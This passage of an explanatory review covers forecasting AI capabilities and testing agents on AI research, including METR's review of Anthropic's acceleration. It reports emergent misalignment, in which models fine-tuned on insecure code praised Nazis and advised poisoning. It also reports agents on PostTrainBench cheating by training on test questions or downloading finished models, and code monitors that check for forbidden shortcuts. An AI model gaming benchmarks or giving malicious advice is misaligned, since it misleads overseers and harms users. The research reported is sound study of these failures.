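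However, customers care about performance on tasks, which does not always improve as loss falls. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the other 28, scores either fell, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to be useful or showed no trend.

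Small differences in method changed the results. On a test of common sense, scores went up and down in one study and followed a clean curve in another, although both trained models on the same collection of web text. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In another comparison, changing the text sample used to measure the loss changed which of two training datasets looked better.

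The 39% comes from one set of tasks and one family of simple curves, so it is not a general rate at which abilities can be predicted. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may overcome some of the difficulty, and later work partly supports this. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network that learns the shapes of past curves. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve, and it also worked on tasks and model families it was not trained on. However, it needs a model's earlier scores on a task, so it cannot forecast an ability that nobody has tested yet.

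*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that poor tuning had made scaling laws look less reliable in small models than they are. Tuning means choosing the settings for a training run, such as how strongly each batch of text changes the model. No law was visible with 4 combinations of settings per model size, but an accurate one appeared with 256, even in models with only 4 million adjustable numbers. Small errors still compounded when the law was extended to larger models.

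That result concerns loss, and it is less certain that loss predicts ability. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on evidence that models trained on the same text have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if nobody can predict those abilities beforehand. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study in which models with nearly identical loss had substantially different abilities. It also notes that earlier forecasting methods had not been tried on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming, which are closer to research than most of the 46 tasks.

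Training after pretraining also makes new abilities harder to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this later training can substantially change a model's results without any more pretraining. A forecast based on pretraining alone would miss the effects of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### Forecasting a run from its first fifth

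Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested forecasts of later training as well. They collected 682 real training runs, showed a forecaster the first 20% of each run together with its settings, description and code, and asked for the rest of the curve. They scored the forecasts by

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast) / (error from repeating the last known value),

averaged over many runs. A perfect forecast gets 1, and one no better than assuming that nothing will change gets 0.

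The best language model had a forecasting skill of 0.66 on the smooth loss curves of pretraining and imitation training, compared with 0.62 for the best program that only extends curves. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the figures fell to 0.43 and 0.13. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail. The rewards measure success on the training tasks, so the forecasters were struggling with an easier problem than predicting transfer to other tasks.

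Two of the language models also correctly judged which run would do better in all 36 pairs from one set of runs. They relied on a description of a change to the code, which took effect only after the part of the run that they could see. Deciding which experiment should get more computing time is part of research judgement, and in this case a computer can grade it. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model on public records of past runs, and it matched the best language model on loss curves. Companies might be able to train this part of research judgement directly, without waiting for it to carry over from coding.

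### Emergent misalignment

These forecasts all concern scores that people had chosen to track, but training can also change a model in ways nobody thought to check. Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI accidentally discovered the best-known case, emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. GPT-4o then wrote insecure code, as it had been trained to, but it also praised the Nazis, wrote that AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who was fed up with her husband to bake him muffins laced with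 antifreeze.

The GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave such answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never did. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on insecure code presented as being for teaching, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. A trial on a smaller model would not have given much warning, because GPT-4o mini showed no such change unless the researchers asked it for code.

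Before publishing, the researchers checked whether others would have predicted their results. They gave fellow researchers a long list of possible experimental results, mixing the real ones with other plausible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to the researchers' announcement, reproduced by Boing Boing (2025), the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the mention of Hitler. Including invented results makes it harder for people to claim afterwards that they had expected the real ones. Still, asking people to rate surprise is a less strict test than asking them to forecast results with probabilities.

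Emergent misalignment shows that behaviour can generalise in ways experts don't foresee, but it doesn't show that research skill does the same. GPT-4o's pretraining data included plenty of villainous talk, which the model could already imitate, so the extra training only had to make it do so more often. OpenAI's researchers similarly concluded that pretraining teaches a model many personalities, and that training on insecure code or bad medical advice strengthens a "misaligned" one. Research judgement could improve just as unexpectedly if models already have some of it from pretraining, but this is much less likely if they would have to learn it from scratch.

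The effect has held up in other models. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and got malicious answers about 40% of the time. But some details are fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that the length of the answers in the training data explained much of the cure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the rival explanations make different predictions and each is based on a different mix of models and data, so nobody can yet compare them fairly.

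### Predicting side effects once people know to look

Since then, some researchers have found regularities that would have made the surprise smaller. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they then gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. They did the same with flattery. The two rates followed a simple rule:

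*z*(new subject) ≈ *a* + *b* × *z*(trained subject).

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With the invented values *a* = −1 and *b* = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 16% of the time. If it gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time, it would give unsafe repair advice 34% of the time.

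Roughly the same line fitted models of different sizes from different companies. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a model out of the calculation and then predicted its results, the line typically explained about two thirds of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% of the variation in flattery, though some predictions were much worse. The method also requires first training several models and testing them on both subjects, so researchers must already know what to look for. Betley's team could have used it to estimate how much misalignment to expect only after someone had discovered the misalignment.

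Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) compared ways of forecasting many side effects of training at once in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They trained three models to show more of one trait, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured how the others in a set of 24 changed. They then correlated each forecast with the actual side effects of imitation training. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecast ranked the side effects perfectly, and 0 that it was no help.

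| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the actual side effects |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions from a description | up to 0.35 |
| One of the trained models' predictions about itself | 0.23 |

Some unexpected side effects were also unwelcome. For example, training models to be more cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. Imitation and reinforcement learning also had different side effects when used to train the same trait. The correlation between the two sets of side effects was only 0.42, so lessons from one method may not hold for the other. Hunter and colleagues conclude that generalisation "remains hard to predict", though they ran each combination only once, so some of the unexplained variation may be due to chance.

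Experiments on other models predicted better than any forecast from theory or description. A company can run such experiments on a small model before it trains a large one, but GPT-4o mini shows how a small model's results can mislead. The model itself may also contain signs that take less work to check. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help to predict which questions would later draw misaligned answers. These studies all concern traits that an AI judge can score from a short reply. Nobody has yet found a similar rule for how practice at coding affects the choice of research questions.

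### The record of forecasts

Expert surveys about benchmarks are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In one survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult coding test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

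The comparison isn't exact, because the test's problems keep changing. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set from the third quarter of 2025, and models may score lower on later sets. The institute will still count the result as at least 33%, so by its rules the forecast for 2026 was far too low. The institute had already seen experts and superforecasters underestimate progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

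The panel also forecast METR's time horizons. To measure these, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and runs a model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the model succeeds at those rates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the institute's survey of April 20 to May 11, 2026, in which the median forecast for the 80% horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours. The horizon had already reached 3.1 hours in May, so the forecast would be right only if progress almost stopped.

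*AI 2027* made the opposite error. Later grading found that progress had been fast, but slower than the scenario predicted.

Expert panels may be cautious about predicting a break with past experience, while scenario writers have to make each development follow quickly from the last. Whatever the reasons, some forecasts are too early and others too late, so a forecaster can't correct for the errors by moving every date forward. The record of past forecasts is also short, and a panel that underestimates progress on one benchmark will probably underestimate it on similar ones for the same reason.

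### A steady index and an unknown threshold

Broad measures of AI progress have risen much more steadily than measures of single skills. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since late 2024. Meanwhile, models have gone from failing some tests to getting nearly perfect scores, and have barely improved on others.

The way Epoch calculates the index helps to explain how both can be true. It treats each model as having one general ability *C* and each benchmark as having a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*, and estimates them all together from

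expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

On a hypothetical benchmark with *s* = 0.2, a model 20 points below the benchmark's difficulty would be expected to score about 2%. If the index rises by 15 points a year, the expected score would be 27% after one year and 88% after two. A steady rise in general ability would therefore produce a sudden rise on this benchmark, and anyone who knew *D* could predict when.

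Nobody knows *D* for research judgement, because it has no accepted benchmark, and researchers estimate a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models that have taken it. If informed guesses about *D* differed by 45 points, the forecast dates would differ by three years even if everyone agreed about the trend. The formula also assumes that one general ability underlies every score. Research judgement might depend partly on something else, in which case models could pass the expected point on the index and still lack research judgement.

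Time horizons have the same limitation. They grow steadily for a reason that the 20-step example makes clear. With independent mistakes, the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time has

*L* = ln 0.8 / ln *p*

steps. That is 11 steps at an accuracy of 98% per step and 22 at 99%, so each halving of the error rate doubles the length. The 80% horizon was about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Growth from there to 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 means a doubling roughly every four months, although METR revised its tasks in between.

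A regular trend in horizons predicts when an ability will arrive only if someone knows what horizon it requires. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, two forecasters estimated the 80% horizon an AI would need to be a superhuman coder. One put it at about a month and a half of working time and the other at 10 years. The second figure is 80 times the first, a difference of a little over six doublings, which would take about two years at the recent rate. The second forecaster's own 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. Progress across that range would take more than four years at the same rate, and this is for coding, the part of research that is easiest to grade.

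The steady trends since 2024 count against a model leaping several years ahead in one release. If research judgement grows out of the same general ability as other skills, it should arrive at some point along those trends. But under the formula, a skill can go from nearly absent to fairly reliable within two years without any break in the trend. Forecasters would have a better chance of predicting this if they had scores for parts of research judgement while those scores were still low, just as Schaeffer and colleagues could see GPT-3 learning arithmetic once they counted how many digits it got wrong.

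## Tests of AI systems on AI research

AI agents have become very good at AI research tasks that a program can mark, but they did badly on the few whole projects that experts have judged. Their results on tests of single research decisions fall in between.

### Engineering with a fixed score

RE-Bench (2025) was an early attempt to compare AI agents with human experts. It has seven engineering problems from machine-learning research, and a program scores the solutions each side produces within a time limit.

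AI has since improved rapidly at this kind of work. In Anthropic's training-code task, a model has to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speed-up depends heavily on how wasteful the original code was, so these results don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all start from the same code.

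PostTrainBench covers more of the research process. It tests agents on post-training, the training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, an agent gets a small pretrained model with 1 to 4 billion adjustable numbers, one chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a benchmark. It chooses its own data and methods, with no starter code or human help. The full test has 28 tasks, one for each combination of four models and seven benchmarks. If an agent makes a model worse, it still gets the model's original score.

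Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, list official results from a version of the test that its developers had hardened against cheating:

| Who did the post-training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8 |
| The companies that made the small models | 51.1 |

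Claude Opus 4.8 closed about 60% of the gap between no post-training and the companies' own work:

(33.8 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 0.60.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) reports that the best agent scored 23.2% on the original version in March 2026. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model instead of training one. The comparison with companies is not quite fair to either side. Companies can use far more computing power than the agent, which gets one chip for ten hours, but they have to make a model good at many tasks, while the agent prepares it for one benchmark at a time.

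Newer results are slightly higher but harder to compare with earlier ones. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on only one of the four small models. That overall score combines very different benchmark results. GPT-5.6 Sol's model got 93.5% on a test of calling software functions correctly, but only 13.6% on Arena-Hard, which consists of open-ended requests.

Even when the scoring method is fixed, an agent has to decide what to try next. In Gao and colleagues' own runs, 21% of GPT-5.5's training rounds led to an improvement, compared with 49% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's model ran fewer than half as many rounds but reached a higher final score, 36.4% against 27.8%. Better choice of experiments may explain part of the difference. In 10 of its 28 runs, DeepSeek's model also had a larger model teach the small one, a simple method that the rules allow but GPT-5.5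 never used.

### Teaching a model to do post-training

Gao and colleagues also tried to teach these skills directly. They turned research papers and existing tests into 281 practice tasks and had stronger AI models attempt them. They kept 324 sessions in which the agent worked sensibly and measurably improved the model it was training, then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly released model, to imitate those sessions.

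Qwen's PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8% in the same set of runs, though GPT-5.5 ran at only a medium reasoning setting. Qwen improved the small model in 11 of the 28 tasks before this training and in 26 afterwards.

A good result was a poor guide to whether a session was worth imitating. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen on sessions selected in three different ways and tested it on a shorter version of the test. It scored 26.1% when they had selected sessions only for their results, 30.7% when they had selected only for sensible behaviour, and 53.3% when they had selected for both.

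Much of what Qwen learned was practical know-how, such as setting up a model to stop when it has finished its answer. Even within post-training, its gains varied between tasks, depending on what it had practised. It did well on school mathematics, science and health questions, which were common in the practice tasks. It was weaker on competition mathematics, where it had few good sessions to imitate because even the stronger agents had rarely made progress. It also did poorly on Arena-Hard, where large gains often require using a bigger model as a teacher, which none of the sessions showed how to do.

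### Choosing between ideas

Other tests cover a single research decision. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from published papers. Each pair shared a goal, such as getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and the task was to predict which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea came out after GPT-4.1's original training data ended.

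The trained system was right 77% of the time. Without this training, GPT-4.1 was right 52% of the time, even with the same search tool, and more advanced reasoning models such as o3 did little better.

Wen and colleagues also compared the system with 25 specialists in language processing on 45 difficult pairs. Five specialists judged each pair, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the system, a difference of seven pairs. Counting only the specialist who did best on each topic would raise the human score to 60.0%, two pairs behind the system. The specialists spent only about nine minutes on each answer, far less than a researcher would spend before committing months to a project.

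As a further check, Wen and colleagues tested the system on 33 pairs that included unpublished ideas, so it could not have read the results anywhere. It got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), similarly found that small models with this kind of training matched or beat leading models without it. It did not test whether a research agent would produce better work if such a model ranked its ideas.

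Anthropic tested a more ordinary decision, choosing the next step in an investigation. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

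This does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when they had gone wrong. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Suppose researchers take such detours in a fraction *q* of their decisions and choose well in the rest. Then

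chance that the model's step is better = 0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*).

This exceeds 50% only if *q* is above 0.68, so researchers would have to be wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions. The models could still be useful as a second opinion. The rise from 51% to 64% is also a sign of progress, unless the judge simply prefers suggestions from newer Claude models.

### Why inventing an idea is harder

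Choosing between two ideas is easier than inventing one, partly because a guess is right half the time. Researchers have also already screened the ideas, since even the losing one in a published pair was usually good enough to implement and test. The chooser never has to recognise when both ideas are poor and a different question would be more useful. Anthropic's test requires a little more invention, because the model proposes its own next step, but a person has already chosen the problem.

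A good chooser can still make up for some lack of invention. Suppose that one in a hundred of a model's ideas is worth pursuing. A judge approves 77% of the good ideas and, by mistake, 23% of the bad ones. The share of approved ideas that are worth pursuing is then

(0.77 × 0.01) / (0.77 × 0.01 + 0.23 × 0.99) = 3.3%.

The judge has more than tripled the share of good ideas, but 29 out of every 30 ideas it approves are still bad. An AI company could test them all if each experiment took half an hour, but not if each required a large training run. A judge also can't help if the model never comes up with a good idea.

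### Two open research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent could not find the answer online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

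They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about whether a language model's personality consists of separate traits that researchers can control by changing the model's weights. The other was about designing an alarm to warn users when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, additional credit for chips, and full internet access. It could delegate work to copies of itself and get feedback from AI reviewers. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no advice about the research.

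The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing computers and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving 2 out of 6 to the paper on personality and 1 out of 6 to the one on the alarm. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the writing, and conclusions the evidence did not support.

The agents began well, with ideas that resembled the authors' own early approaches. They tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up too quickly. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches in fourteen hours, then spent most of its remaining time arguing that the kind of alarm it had been looking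 for could not work. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human reviewers. In fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments, although each spent less than half of its $3,000. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had invented or hidden results to make their papers look better.

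A reviewer was interested in one minor finding, that training a model to copy only the style of misaligned answers did not make it behave badly in general. This adds a detail to the research on emergent misalignment.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators, who study AI agents for a living, to predict the results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak recommendation to accept. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but this did not happen.

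To check whether the problem was specific to one model or its software, Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about the alarm to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software. It found a more realistic dataset but made most of the same mistakes. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left.

Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. An agent that produced acceptable work 30% of the time would still fail on both about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They also co-authored the evaluation, whose core team includes people known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team did release its reviews and logs so that others could check them. It couldn't test Anthropic's strongest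 models, and companies have since released better models.

### Ten safety problems with clear scores

The same model did much better when it had a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways of training bad behaviour out of small AI models. They chose ten kinds of behaviour, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each for up to 48 hours, repeating the following cycle:

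1. The agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results that the other agents have posted.
2. It proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the model, and the agent shares the result.

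Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. On each benchmark, the agent's score was the fraction of the possible improvement that it had achieved:

*f* = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

Chen and colleagues combined these fractions using the geometric mean, so an agent could not score well if it neglected one benchmark. For example, fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.55 but a geometric mean of 0.32. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

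The agents reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour, and the improvements carried over to tests the agents had not seen. The best method for each behaviour also worked on a benchmark that Chen and colleagues had kept hidden. The methods they selected for further testing still improved results on the hidden benchmark when applied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Nearly all the improvements also held in long conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. The variety of benchmarks mattered because improving results on a single one did not produce a method that worked more generally.

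For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, usually within a working day. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not improve them, while the best AI method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison of research ability.

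The work may also have required little originality. Of the agents' methods for reducing flattery, 98% used the same basic approach, which was well known from the literature. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than those that chose their own direction. On these problems, trying many variations and measuring the results seems to have been enough.

In an early study of more realistic training, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. With only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 brought the unfinished version's score on the same ten behaviours to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. However, the unfinished version had already received some safety training.

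An earlier Anthropic experiment had less success with larger models. Agents looked for ways a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance normally lost with a weak supervisor, while two researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of Anthropic's products.

Chen and colleagues say that their findings may not apply to research whose results are hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in such research, AI could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The agents in the shadow evaluations made errors that experts noticed easily, so those projects don't test this worry.

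### Transfer, training or elicitation

Claude Opus 4.8 failed at two open questions and succeeded at ten scored problems within the same few months. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the scoring probably explains much of the difference in results. When a task has a score, an agent learns within an hour whether a method works, so it can succeed even if many of its ideas are poor. Without a score, it has to judge for itself whether a failed experiment means that the idea is wrong or that the test was too weak.

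The model may have shown poor judgement because skills from coding and mathematics did not transfer to research decisions, because companies had not trained models enough on such decisions, or because it had the ability but did not use it. Researchers call the last problem weak elicitation, and better instructions, better tools or more time to think may solve it.

The evidence for weak elicitation is mixed. In earlier trials by Kirgis and colleagues, Opus 4.8 wrote considerably worse papers when it could not reason before answering. But neither changing the model and its software nor asking Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' instructions made much difference. The AI reviewers' criticisms suggest that models can recognise some bad research even when they don't know how to improve it. However, the reviewers had only bad papers to review, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised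 a good one.

The explanation that models lack relevant training has stronger support, at least for narrower skills. Training on a few hundred examples more than doubled Qwen's score at post-training, and training on 6,000 outcomes improved GPT-4.1's judgments of ideas from close to chance to fairly good. The same outcomes raised the accuracy of the older GPT-3.5 only from 45% to 54%, so the training may have relied on abilities that GPT-4.1 already had. Neither result shows that similar training would help with a whole project.

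Models may lack good research judgement both because they were not trained in it and because their other training did not transfer to it. If practice at coding had taught them good research judgement, companies would not need to train it separately. The models that were not trained to predict which ideas would work failed to do so, which suggests that transfer was weak in 2025, but those models had far less reinforcement learning than current ones.

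Experiments could separate the three explanations if experts graded the resulting projects without knowing which model had produced them:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Give the same model better instructions, tools and feedback | Its projects become much better without further training |
| Missing training | Train a copy on research decisions, and another copy on the same amount of unrelated work | Only the first copy's projects improve |
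| Missing transfer | Compare projects from before and after a long period of training on coding | Coding improves but the projects do not |

AI companies are best placed to run these experiments because they can save versions of a model before and after each stage of training. They would need to run more than two projects with each version. If the true success rate were 30%, ten projects in a row would fail only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ = 0.028), so ten straight failures would make a rate that high unlikely. Telling a success rate of 10% from one of 30% would take dozens of projects, and each one requires an unpublished question and an expert willing to spend days on the review.

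## Records from inside AI companies

AI companies hold much of the data that outside researchers lack, such as training logs, scores for unreleased models and records of the work staff hand over to AI. They usually publish only selected figures, but in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR examine many of these records directly.

### What METR examined

METR's assessment ran for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

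*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, contains METR's list of what it saw. The list includes benchmark scores for internal models, past gains in training efficiency, computing power used for training in each domain, headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and forecasts of a future model's results.

Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests and, midway through the review, it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR worked only from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

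Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR had previously thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on adding computing power.

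### A steeper line on a benchmark index

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic had previously reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (a system card is a technical report that a company publishes with a new model). METR's estimate is higher because it added newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

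These newer models also make a lasting acceleration more plausible, though a few months of data cannot show how long it will last. The released models alone could be explained by a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview being unusually good and the pace otherwise unchanged. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have benefited from extra computing power, since leaked information described it as belonging to a new, larger class of models. In that case, progress might later slow again.

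METR's confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

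Anthropic's models also now get nearly perfect scores on many benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure. In the formula for the Epoch index, with the same illustrative steepness of 0.2 as before, a model that moves from 98% to 99% on a benchmark has gained

(ln(0.99/0.01) − ln(0.98/0.02)) / 0.2 = 3.5 points.

At 15 points a year, that is about three months of progress, so one wrongly marked answer on a 100-question test could look like three months' improvement.

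### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but this estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. METR thinks that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. It is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training runs was not what sped up the company's progress.

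The interviews suggest more than one cause of the acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but now try far more ideas with AI's help. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor. New researchers bring their own research judgement, so acceleration from hiring may owe little to what Anthropic's models have learned.

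Several critics think METR gives AI too much credit. Ball reports in Hyperdimensional that David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both writing in a personal capacity, were sceptical. The objections were that the public report lacked empirical rigour, largely because of its redactions, and that Anthropic's spending on computing power seemed to be growing even faster than its models' abilities. Ball adds that METR ruled out only training compute. Companies also use computing power to run the AI systems that write code, create training data and analyse results, and they have increased this use enormously since 2024 and 2025.

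Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, turns the objection into a calculation. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If AI doubles a company's research labour and its R&D compute (the computing power that runs experiments) stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its R&D compute, progress becomes twice as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying that proportion to METR's 80% gives AI a share of about 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half, and says this doesn't depend on the specific equation.

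He assumes that Anthropic expanded its R&D compute in step with AI's help, because researchers with more ideas need more chips to test them. The public cannot check this. AI also arguably deserves credit for the extra chips if the company bought them because AI had made its researchers more productive. For a forecast, though, it matters whether the acceleration required those chips. If doubling the pace requires doubling the chips, the acceleration is not software-driven and is limited by how fast the company can obtain chips.

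METR looked for obstacles of this kind and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data over the next 12 months. It therefore sees a significant risk of even faster progress. However, METR is not confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

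### Anthropic's estimates and its threshold

Anthropic had published lower figures in the preceding months. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report said AI made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without it. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the overall speedup was more than twofold. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

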